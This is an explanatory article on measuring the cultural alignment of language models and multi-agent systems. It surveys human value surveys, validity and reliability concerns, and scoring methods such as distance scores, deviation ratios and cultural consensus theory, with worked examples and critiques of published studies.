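# Measuring the cultural alignment of language models and multi-agent systems

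## What cultural alignment is and how it can be measured

Cultural alignment is the degree to which an AI system's answers or behaviour match the values common in a particular population. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a large body of existing text. It can also be a multi-agent system, in which several agents driven by language models affect one another through messages, votes, trades or shared resources. The population is usually that of a country, but it can also be an ethnic group or a profession. Cultural alignment matters because people in many countries use the same few models, and those models learned mainly from English-language internet text, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A model advising a user in Cairo on a family quarrel may therefore rely on assumptions more common in Boston.

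Researchers measure cultural alignment in two main ways. In direct questioning, they ask a model about values, usually with questions from a human survey, and score the answers. With an outcome measure, they give a model or a group of agents a task and score the result, such as who got the money or whether a simulated village survived.

Definitions of cultural alignment differ, and the choice of definition affects a model's score. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines alignment with a culture as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects common beliefs in that culture about what is desirable and proper. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model's responses to match the whole distribution of judgments in the community across many culturally sensitive situations. Suppose 60 per cent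 of a community would move an ailing parent into the family home and 40 per cent would look for a care home. A model that always recommends the family home reflects the common belief but does not match the distribution. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) collect further definitions, some of which include art, law and custom, and doubt that alignment is a property of a model at all.

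### Knowledge, imitation and default values

A model can know a norm without giving it any weight. Tests of culture often treat "Singaporeans value being on time" as the same kind of fact as the location of the Merlion statue in Singapore (both examples are from Orlowski and colleagues). A model could get every such item right and still tell a Singaporean user that arriving forty minutes late doesn't matter much. Similarly, an anthropologist can describe a village's marriage rules exactly without following them herself. Yao and colleagues separate values from factual knowledge because values guide and justify what people do, so one value can apply to many situations that no list of facts covers.

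Imitating a culture on request is another ability. A cultural persona is an instruction to answer or act as a member of a given culture, for instance as a schoolteacher from Jordan. The values a model shows without such an instruction are its default values, and the two sets of values can differ widely. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reviews an earlier test of five models from OpenAI's GPT family, whose answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a nationality in the prompt brought the later GPT versions closer to the survey data for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but some Western bias remained. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar partial correction for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

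Whether a model's default answers or its answers under a persona matter depends on the use. Most people who ask a model for advice do not state their nationality, so they get the default answers. A researcher who wants to simulate a panel of Jordanian voters needs the persona. Even a good persona score does not show whether the model has learned an accurate picture of Jordanian opinion or a stereotype that happens to fall near the average.

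### The human data

Any score needs a reference population, the people whose answers or behaviour serve as the standard. The most common source is the World Values Survey, which has asked people in over 120 countries about their social, political, economic, religious and cultural values since 1981 (Center for Political Studies, *World Values Survey*). Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, contains 97,220 interviews from 66 countries and territories (GESIS, *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*). An eighth wave began in January 2024. Until its data are available, researchers will mostly compare a model released in 2026 with answers that people gave four to nine years earlier.

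Tests built on the survey can be large and still fairly cheap. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) combined 101 of the survey's questions with thirteen country conditions and sixteen model-prompt pairs, for a total of 21,008 answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

Social scientists condense hundreds of survey questions into a few dimensions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel place societies on a map with two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes countries' relative positions as very stable since the early 1980s, even as societies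 drift towards secular-rational and self-expression values.

Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* scores countries from roughly 0 to 100 on six dimensions:

- individualism: how far people feel independent of larger groups;
- power distance: how far the less powerful accept and expect an unequal distribution of power;
- masculinity: how far a society endorses the use of force, and how sharply it divides the emotional roles of men and women;
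- uncertainty avoidance: how uneasy a society is with ambiguity;
- long-term orientation: whether people prepare for a changing future or take the past as their moral guide;
- indulgence: how freely people may follow their impulses.

Hofstede warns that the numbers mean nothing in themselves and that only the worldwide pattern counts.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz starts from individuals. His *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They form a circle in which neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict, so pursuing achievement tends to get in the way of benevolence. Samples from 67 nations support this structure. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, a later paper by Schwartz, Cieciuch and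 colleagues, divides the same circle into 19 values.

In Schwartz's theory, a person's values are priorities, ordered by importance relative to one another. A model that rates all ten values "very important" therefore gives almost no information about its priorities.

### What a country average hides

Hofstede's scores and the Inglehart-Welzel map describe countries, but people within a country differ in their values. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. They also cite Hofstede's acknowledgement that country of residence accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variance in his survey responses.

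A simplified case shows what it means for 80 per cent of the variance in values to lie within countries. Suppose two countries are the same size, and values in each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the other 20 per cent of the variance lies between the countries, their averages are one within-country standard deviation apart. When one person is picked at random from each country, the person from the country with the lower average will score higher about 24 per cent of the time. If only 4.2 per cent of the variance lies between the countries, this rises to about 38 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent expected if the averages were equal.

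Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend country averages in *On “Nationology”*. They argue that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging over many people removes random noise and leaves a nation's central tendency. Critics and defenders are partly answering different questions. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, treat the comparison of societies and the comparison of individual minds as separate traditions with separate goals. An average can show that one society is, on the whole, more secular than another, but using it to describe an individual citizen is a mistake that social scientists call the ecological fallacy. Experimenters risk this mistake whenever they tell a single simulated agent to have "Japanese" power distance, because they are applying a country's score to an agent that stands for one person.

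Comparing averages can also make a model seem more aligned than it is. If half a country answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the mean exactly but gives an answer that nobody in the country gave. Two studies found something similar. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compared 10 language models with people in 10 countries across 12 subject areas. Even where the models matched the human consensus, as on perceptions of corruption, they tended to agree with one another more than people do. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people in each of four communities (China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore) and kept every individual's answers. Models that simulated members of these communities narrowed the range of views and leaned towards particular subgroups.

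### Four kinds of measurement

In any experiment on cultural alignment, researchers choose whether to study one model or a group of interacting models, and whether to record answers about values or the result of a process. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Answers about values | Result of a process |
|---|---|---|
| **A single model** | A model rates the importance of tradition in life from 1 to 5. | A model draws up a clinic's holiday rota, and a researcher counts how often it puts religious festivals ahead of seniority. |
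| **An interacting group** | Five agents debate whether a village should keep an old harvest rite, and each then rates the importance of tradition. | Five agents, each in charge of a department, divide a budget of 100 units, and a researcher records the shares. |

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often give neutral or safety-minded replies to direct survey questions, which is one reason to look beyond their answers. Its method turns a question about the importance of religion into a decision about workplace policy with two options. Khan and colleagues came closer to real use by having GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asking models which version they preferred. These tests are not sharply separate from surveys, since a choice in a hypothetical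 dilemma is still an answer to a question, but they require the model to give something up in order to choose.

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists four components of a multi-agent system: the agents, their environment, the rules of interaction and the pattern of organisation. Only the first is present when a researcher gives a questionnaire to one model. The case for studying groups is that new behaviour can emerge from the other three, even when the designer has fixed all the rules in advance.

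### Validity and reliability

Respect for tradition is a construct, a theoretical quantity that researchers can measure only through indicators such as survey answers. A score has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the classic check, in which measures of the same construct should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they correlate with measures of something else. For example, two questionnaires on tradition should rank a set of models in much the same order. If one of them agrees more with a test of politeness than with the other questionnaire, it probably measures politeness.

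A score has predictive validity if it predicts behaviour outside the test. Suppose one model rates obedience to parents highly and another rates it low. If the rating has predictive validity, the first model should more often advise a user to consult her parents before changing career. Economists who ask people what they would pay for a clean river can sometimes compare the answers with real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies their methods to language models and notes that a model has nothing at stake in its answer, so any link between what it says and what it does has to be tested by experiment.

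Ecological validity is the extent to which a test resembles the situations in which people use the system. Users rarely ask for anything like a tick-box item on sexism, whereas a reference letter for a job candidate is an ordinary request. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) uses both, and applies the term to the agreement between test scores and behaviour in such realistic tasks. That usage combines ecological validity with predictive validity, but it is useful to distinguish them because a test can resemble real use and still predict behaviour poorly.

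A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same score. A model that rates tradition 4, 4 and 4 on three occasions is reliable on that item, while one that rates it 2, 5 and 3 is not. Repeating a measurement is easy with a model, but *Validity Without Ground Truth* notes that a score may be steady within one version of a model and shift when the developer releases the next, a problem that does not arise with human subjects.

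A measure must be highly reliable to be valid, but high reliability does not guarantee validity, as Jung and colleagues note. For example, a model with a habit of agreeing might answer "agree" (4 out of 5) to both "Children should obey their parents" and "Children should feel free to disobey their parents". Survey designers include such reversed items and flip their scores, so the second 4 counts as a 2. The average is 3 every time, which a reader would take for a steady, moderate view on obedience, even though the answers reflect only the model's habit of agreeing.

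Large-scale testing has found something similar. *GYROval* (2026) summarises a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. In people, scores on ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated, as they should be (-0.69 to -0.82). In the models, they were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, the tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the content, accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance in the models' answers and 9 to 16 per cent in people's. The models' scores were therefore consistent but mostly measured response bias.

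### Sensitivity and format dependence

A useful score must also be sensitive, meaning that it changes when the values being measured differ. If survey data show that tradition matters far more in one country than in another, a sensitive test of a model given personas from the two countries should show a gap in the same direction, provided that the model can represent the difference. Economists use a similar check called the scope test, in which people should value a larger good at least as highly as a smaller one it contains. Such checks are attractive because researchers can use them without knowing the true value, as long as they know which way the answer should move.

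Format dependence means that a model's answers change for reasons that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options. Wording can also change the answers. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) gave LaMDA, a 2022 Google model, near-equivalent versions of a question about family. The versions differed in phrases such as "important" and "unimportant", and the answers diverged.

Sensitivity and format dependence both appear as a change in the score. In Khan and colleagues' human survey data, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they reversed the answer options, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number, the answers of five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often shifted by more than that. A researcher who saw a shift of 0.15 between a Nigerian and a French persona could not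 treat it as a cultural difference without first checking how much the same model's answers shift when the persona is fixed and the options are reordered. If that shift is also 0.15, the test has shown format dependence but not sensitivity.

### Why an outcome needs a theory

A budget share is an objective measure of an outcome, but it can have many causes besides the agents' values. Suppose the five agents in the table split their 100 units equally, 20 each. They may care about equality, or the rules may have required unanimous consent, so that any agent could block a smaller share. Under majority voting, the same agents with the same values might have given three departments 33, 33 and 34 units and the other two nothing.

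Resources affect a group's decisions as much as rules do. Suppose five departments each need at least 30 units to stay open, and there aren't enough units for all of them. An equal split would close all five, so a group of committed egalitarians may well fund only three, which looks like favouritism. Schwartz similarly says that people's circumstances make some values easier to act on than others. Wealthy people can pursue power more readily, for example, and parents of small children hold back from risky adventures. Yao and colleagues add that people reach similar answers from different value priorities. An equal split could come from universalism, or from conformity if each agent copies whoever spoke first.

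Chance also affects the results. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and an early remark can change the outcome of a whole discussion. Suppose a group must settle on one of two conventions, and chance makes each equally likely. Three complete simulations will all produce the same convention one time in four, and an experimenter who stopped there could mistake that result for a cultural preference.

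An outcome is evidence about values only if a theory specifies, before the first run, which value should affect the result, in which direction, and through what mechanism. For example, if one of the five agents is a director who proposes the division, agents with high power-distance personas should accept smaller shares from the director than agents with low power-distance personas do, given the same rules, budget and backbone model (the language model that drives the agents). The gap should shrink or disappear when no agent has the title of director. This pattern, over many runs, would be hard to attribute to the voting rule or to chance.

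A difference in how two groups of agents divide a budget shows that personas change what agents do, but not whether either group behaves like any particular group of people. Measuring cultural alignment also requires data on how people from the population named in the personas divide a budget under the same rules, which the World Values Survey does not include.

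## Scoring a model's survey answers against a country's

After putting survey questions to a model, researchers calculate how close its answers are to a population's. The usual formula has a serious weakness, because a model can score fairly well for very different countries by giving the same moderate answers for all of them.

### From questionnaire to score

Researchers first choose the questions. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey contains about 260, and some make little sense to ask a model. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, dropped items about income, health and personal experience, and changed "your life" to "human life" in others so that models would refuse less often. *Carefully Considering Culture* kept some personal items but put them in the third person, for instance by asking how someone from Peru would answer a question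 about going without food. This wording elicits the model's beliefs about Peruvians rather than the opinions it gives as its own, which Libovický's wording elicits.

Researchers next decide whether to give the model a persona. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "an average person" from a country, but a persona can also describe an individual's age, class and education. Researchers then decide whether to ask in English or in the country's main language. If they translate the questions, native speakers usually have to correct the translation, as they did for Libovický's German and Czech versions.

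A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. To get its answer to a survey question, researchers can either take the most probable word every time (greedy decoding) or draw words at random according to their probabilities (sampling). This choice can decide the result. Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared gaps between a model's answers and the population's mean answers. On this measure, the United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. A 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, asked to reason before answering, was 0.022 from American opinion with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. With sampling, the model was about as close to Americans as some other Western countries are, but with greedy decoding it was further from them than Iranians are.

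Sampling helps only if researchers draw enough answers. Earlier studies typically drew one to ten per question, but Libovický needed about 100 for a stable estimate of the squared gap and several hundred to compare whole distributions of answers.

To score a model, researchers turn each reply into a number, decide what to do with refusals, and combine repeated answers into a mean, a majority answer or a distribution. They have to summarise the human answers in a similar way before comparing the two. Researchers have no agreed method for the comparison, and the 25 earlier studies in Libovický's review used at least eight different measures. Khan and colleagues found that details of format, such as the order of the answer options, add further variation.

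### Matching individual respondents

An early version of the procedure compared models with individual people. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, paired 303 Egyptian respondents to the World Values Survey with 303 American respondents of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described each person to four models from 2023, using these traits and the person's region, and asked 30 survey questions in English and in Arabic. Each question had four paraphrases. The models answered each paraphrase five times, and the most common of the five answers counted.

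The hard score is the share of answers that match the real person's exactly. The soft score gives partial credit when the answer options have an order:

soft score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

If a person answered 1 on a four-point scale and the model answered 2, the hard score is 0 and the soft score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For questions without ordered options, the soft score also requires an exact match.

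AlKhamissi and colleagues left out every question on which the two counterparts had given the same answer. This makes the hard score a fairly strict test of sensitivity, because a model that ignores the persona's country can match at most one person in each pair. The soft score is more lenient. If the Egyptian answered 2 and the American 4, a model that answers 3 for both gets a hard score of 0 and a soft score of 0.67 for each person.

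Averaged over the models and both languages, the hard score was 34 per cent for the Americans and 27 per cent for the Egyptians, and the soft scores were 59 and 47 per cent. A score of 100 per cent is not a realistic target, since two real Egyptians with the same six traits would often disagree. The gap between the countries is more informative than the scores themselves, and so is the gap within each country, where the models matched upper-class and highly educated respondents better than working-class and less educated ones.

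Asking in Arabic raised GPT-3.5's hard score for Egypt from 23 to 29 per cent, but lowered the score of LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained mainly on English text, from 26 to 23 per cent. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that prompting in a country's language helps only when the model was trained on enough text in that language. They also note that their prompts used Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians do not speak in daily life.

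### The distance score

A score now in common use compares the model with the whole country. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, took the most common answer in each country to each of 260 questions, collected the model's answers to the same questions, and calculated:

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two lists of answers) / (largest possible distance)

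The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared gaps on each item. Xu and colleagues then multiply it by 100. Unless researchers first put all items on the same scale, items with longer scales dominate, because a ten-point item can contribute up to 81 to the sum and a four-point item at most 9.

An invented example shows how the score behaves. The model answers four items, each on a four-point scale, once with a persona from country A and once with a persona from country B.

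| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model as a citizen of A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model as a citizen of B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The largest possible gap on each item is 3, so the largest possible distance is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. The model's distance from A is √(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 1.41, which gives a score of 1 − 1.41/6, or about 0.76. Its distance from B is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, for a score of about 0.67.

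Both scores look decent, but the model gave identical answers for both countries. A and B fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint on every item, and A's answers would score only 0.47 as an imitation of B's. The model did well because it stayed near the middle of the scale, where it could never be far from any country's answers. A model can therefore score high despite low sensitivity. Researchers can detect this by swapping the personas. If they score the answers the model gave as a citizen of B against country A, the result is still 0.76, so the persona did not improve the score.

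The example also shows that 0 is a misleading baseline and that some countries are easier to match than others. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5 against A and 0.6 against B on average. No set of answers can score below 0.33 against B, because B's own answers are moderate.

Real countries can be closer together than A and B. Converting Libovický's squared gaps into distance scores (one minus the square root) gives about 0.91 for the United States and the United Kingdom. Germany and Iran get about 0.74, which is the score the average German answers would receive as an imitation of Iranian opinion. Measures based on correlation have the same weakness. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) correlates the share of people in favour of each topic with the share of a model's responses in favour. Correlations between pairs of countries mostly lie between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model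 that reproduced one country perfectly would also look well aligned with many others.

This makes published scores hard to interpret on their own. When Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, personas from 18 countries, its scores ranged from 60 for Kenya to 73 for Canada, with an average of 66. Readers cannot tell from these scores how far the model adjusted its answers to each country. The scores are also not directly comparable with the 0.74 for Germany and Iran, which comes from average answers rather than majority ones. Averaging over countries can also hide changes in individual countries' scores. When Xu and colleagues showed the model five similar questions with the target country's actual answers, the average rose by only about one point, but Bolivia gained eight points and the United States lost five.

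### Answers near the middle

Sukiennik and colleagues found that real models behave much like the one in the example. They gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to ten models, five from American developers and five from Chinese ones, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5. Each model answered as an average person from a given country, three times for every combination of 20 countries and 20 languages. Hofstede's method turns the answers into six scores, one for each cultural dimension, by weighting the differences between answers to pairs of questions and adding a constant. On nearly all six dimensions, the models' scores for the 20 countries clustered near the middle of the scale, while the real countries' scores were much more spread out.

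If closeness to the human scores were the only criterion, India would have been the best-aligned country. But India's own scores are close to the average of the 20 countries, so a model that gives everyone average answers will match India by accident. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues proposed the deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (model's distance from the country)

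The paper's text describes the top of the fraction as the model's distance from the global average, but its equation uses the country's distance. In the equation, the top is the error from predicting the global average for every country, and the bottom is the model's error. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers were closer to the country's than the global average was.

The United States scored 1.99, so the models' error there was about half the forecaster's. Germany followed with 1.13, and Japan, India and Spain were just above 1. The other 15 countries, three-quarters of the total, were below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. On this reading, the models did worse for those 15 than someone who knew only the average. The Chinese models were also better aligned with the United States than with China.

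The deviation ratio is zero for a country exactly at the global average, however well a model represents it, so the ratio is least useful for countries near that average, such as India. It still measures closeness, not whether the model's answers change in the right direction from one country to the next.

A more direct test is whether countries that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested this for 43 countries, using the internal activity of three models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families instead of their answers. Across all 903 pairs of countries, the correlation between distances inside the models and distances in the World Values Survey ranged from 0.28 to 0.54. Geographical distance correlated with the survey at 0.25. The models had therefore learned something about which countries resemble each other, though the weakest correlation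 was only slightly higher than the one for geography. A model that gives bunched answers may still represent differences between countries internally.

### Personas on the cultural map

Researchers can see bunching by plotting a model's answers among real countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) did this for Gemma 4 31B, a recent open-weight model from Google. The model's answers as a "typical human" fell among those of Europe's Catholic countries. Personas from countries near the edges of the map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, moved its answers towards those countries' real positions but consistently fell short. Many of the 2,000 simulated respondents drawn for each persona also landed on the same spot, whereas real respondents from a single country are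 scattered across much of the map.

Abels and colleagues then built personas from real survey respondents. They turned each of a respondent's answers to the questions behind the map into a short description and asked the model to answer other survey questions as that person. For most combinations of model and country, the average prediction across many personas was closer to the country's mean answers than a prediction from the country's name alone. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The largest improvements were for countries that are probably rare in the training data, such as Ghana.

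The simulated answers still varied too little. The usual fix is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, but this also tends to move the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore reweighted the probability of each option. If *p* is the model's original probability for an option with value *r*, the new probability is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*) × e^(β*r*), where *T* controls the spread and they choose β to keep the average unchanged. This brought the spread much closer to that of human answers, even on questions they had not used to set *T*. The method is a good way to forecast survey results, but it gives weaker evidence of what a model has learned about Ghana, because the researchers supplied Ghanaian values and tuned the spread with human data.

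Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, placed far more personas on the map but did not base them on real people. They wrote a persona for every possible combination of ten traits, including religiosity, trust, national pride and happiness, which produced 93,312 personas. A model then answered the map's ten questions as each persona, and a standard statistical method reduced the answers to two coordinates. Without a persona, the answers from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B placed it in the secular, self-expressive corner. With the personas, its answers covered a much wider area than real countries do.

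Models can therefore produce answers far from the middle if the prompt spells out the values. But the traits in the personas overlap heavily with the questions behind the map. A persona described as very happy and trusting will say that it is happy and that most people can be trusted, so to some extent the map only shows that the model followed its instructions. Greco and colleagues also warn that they gave every combination of traits equal weight, though some may hardly exist among real people.

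They ran a more demanding test on 36 other survey questions, comparing the personas' answers with those of real people from the same continent, type of settlement and level of education. The overall match was about 0.8 out of 1, but by a stricter standard only 57 per cent of the comparisons were close matches. As with the distance score, the overall figure can be 0.8 even when many of the matches are poor.

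### What the majority answer leaves out

Xu and colleagues reduce each country to its most common answers, which discards minority views and can make similar countries look different or different countries look alike. If 51 per cent of people in one country approve of divorce and 49 per cent in another do, the majority answers are opposites, although opinion hardly differs. If the figures are 51 and 99 per cent, the majority answers are the same, although nearly half the people in the first country disagree.

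Keeping the whole distribution avoids this. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) uses the Earth Mover's Distance to compare the probability that a model gives each option with the share of people who chose it. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. Suppose 60 per cent of a country answer 1 on a four-point scale and 40 per cent answer 4. A model that always answers 1 would have to move 40 per cent of its probability three steps to match them, so the distance is 1.2 out of a possible 3.

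*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) instead compares models with individual respondents of different social backgrounds in the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. These data are newer than those from the World Values Survey's seventh wave, but mostly limited to Europe.

### Do the answers hang together?

A model can match a country's distribution of answers on every question and still combine answers in ways that people there don't. Suppose half of a country wants religion to have a larger role in society and also thinks that mothers of young children should stay at home, while the other half disagrees with both views. A model that answers yes to each question half the time, independently, would match both distributions exactly. But in a quarter of its runs it would answer yes about religion and no about mothers, a combination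 that nobody in the country holds.

Libovický's self-correlation distance detects this kind of mismatch. For every pair of questions, he calculated how strongly people's answers correlate across the population, and he put the correlations in a table. He made the same table for a model by treating each complete run through the questionnaire as one respondent. The distance between the two tables is based on the squared differences between matching cells. It has no natural unit, so the distances between human populations provide a reference, ranging from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran).

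He tested four small models from 2023 and 2024. Their distances from people ranged from roughly 1.1 to 2.1, all larger than the distance between any two human populations. The Mistral model that came closest to average American opinion had a distance of 1.62. Its answers were too tightly linked, as if each simulated respondent strictly followed one ideology. LLaMA 3 matched the averages less well but the structure better, with a distance of 1.29. Across all the set-ups, models that matched the averages better tended to match the structure somewhat worse.

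Some of this rigidity may come from the procedure. In each run, the model answered all 143 questions in one conversation, so it could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. People also remember what they have just said, but probably less exactly. The measure needs variation between runs, since a model that always gives the same answers has no correlations to calculate. The tests include no large recent models, which may behave differently.

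### Measuring agreement within a group

Cultural consensus theory starts by measuring how much a group agrees. Anthropologists developed it in the 1980s to analyze people's answers to questions about their culture when the researchers don't know the right answers. If the people share a culture, their answers should correlate, and those who know the culture best should agree most with everyone else.

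In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to the World Values Survey. They calculated how strongly each pair of respondents agrees, then found the single pattern that explains the most agreement. Respondents who fit this pattern closely get high "competence" scores. The consensus answer to each question is an average that gives more weight to respondents with higher scores, and the share of variance the pattern explains measures how strong the consensus is.

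They did the same for models, treating ten models with six prompts each as a group of 60 respondents for each country. They could then check separately whether the models reached the same consensus as people and whether they agreed with one another as much as people do. The table gives results for five countries with little ethnic diversity: Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands.

| Subject | Share of questions with the same consensus | Strength of the models' consensus minus people's |
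|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 0.80 | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | −0.31 |

On religion, as on corruption, the models mostly matched the human consensus but agreed on it more strongly than people do. On science and technology, they also agreed with one another more than people do, but on more than half of the questions their shared answer differed from the human consensus. On well-being, where the questions concern hardships such as going without medicine, they neither matched people nor agreed among themselves. A plain distance score would barely distinguish the shared misconceptions about science and technology from the answers on well-being, which are closer to guesswork.

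The excess agreement may come from the prompts, most of which asked how "someone from" the country would answer, without describing any particular person. Sixty guesses about a typical Greek should agree more than sixty Greeks do, even if every guess is well informed. The result for science and technology is more worrying, because guessing about a typical person cannot explain a shared wrong answer.

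Consensus theory may also help predict practical usefulness. In a study that applied it to cultural knowledge, such as food and holidays, newer models followed human patterns of agreement better than older ones, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that the measure was also better at predicting whether a model could help someone from an unfamiliar culture with a practical task, such as recommending a recipe. That is evidence of predictive validity, which the distance score lacks, but it concerns knowledge, not values.

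## Testing whether survey scores hold up

A distance score describes a model only if the answers behind it stay much the same when researchers change details that should not matter. Khan and colleagues tested this on five models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They argue that survey-based studies of cultural alignment usually take three things for granted:

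- stability: the score reflects the model and not the design of the test;
- extrapolability: alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others;
- steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model adopt a particular culture's point of view.

In most of the tests they used greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) and averaged three answers.

### Changing the format

To test stability, Khan and colleagues took 180 questions with four ordered answer options from a collection that combines the World Values Survey with Pew Research Center polls. Reversing the options or asking the model to answer with an option's full text often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data.

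The comparison makes sense for finding out which country a model's default answers resemble. If reversing the order of the options moves the answers as far as the gap between two countries, it can also change which country is nearest. But 0.114 is a fairly low threshold. If the countries' averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries picked at random typically differ by √2 × 0.114, or about 0.16, so a shift of 0.12 exceeds the threshold but is still smaller than a typical gap.

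People's answers depend on format too. Khan and colleagues tested changes that survey researchers also make with human respondents, but they compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with the shifts the same changes would cause in people. Using temperature zero probably also exaggerates the models' shifts. A model might give "agree" a probability of 51 per cent and "disagree" 49 per cent. A new layout that moved two percentage points from "agree" to "disagree" would then flip every answer at temperature zero, but would hardly change the average of several hundred sampled answers.

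The formula for the size of a shift may err in the opposite direction:

effect = |*w*₁*μ*₁ − *w*₂*μ*₂|

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average answers in the two formats, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each format's share of all the answers. Khan and colleagues describe the result as the difference between the averages, but when both formats have the same number of answers, each weight is 0.5 and the formula gives half that difference. For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.6 give an effect of 0.15 instead of 0.3. If Khan and colleagues applied the formula as printed, the real shifts were twice as large as the reported ones.

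A score from a single format is therefore unreliable for these models, whichever measure is used. Researchers can ask every question in both orders and average the answers, which cancels any constant bias towards the first or last option. Khan and colleagues do not report how stable such averages would be.

### Preferences between cover letters

One response to unstable answers is to record what a model chooses instead of asking about its values. Khan and colleagues did this with a simulated hiring task, using cover letters for technology jobs that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural tones. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the original content and length, and each pair of letters represented the two ends of a Hofstede dimension. Five models rated 100 pairs for each of the six dimensions, while the researchers varied four features of the task.

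| What changed | Largest effect | Dimensions with a clear effect (of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating two letters together or separately | 0.168 (indulgence) | 3 |
| A four-, five- or six-point scale | 0.088 (indulgence) | 4 |
| The model's role: hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.367 (long-term orientation) | 3 |
| Rating with or without reasons | 0.770 (long-term orientation) | 3 |

A clear effect here is one with p < 0.01, meaning that when Khan and colleagues randomly shuffled the ratings between the conditions, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred produced an effect as large.

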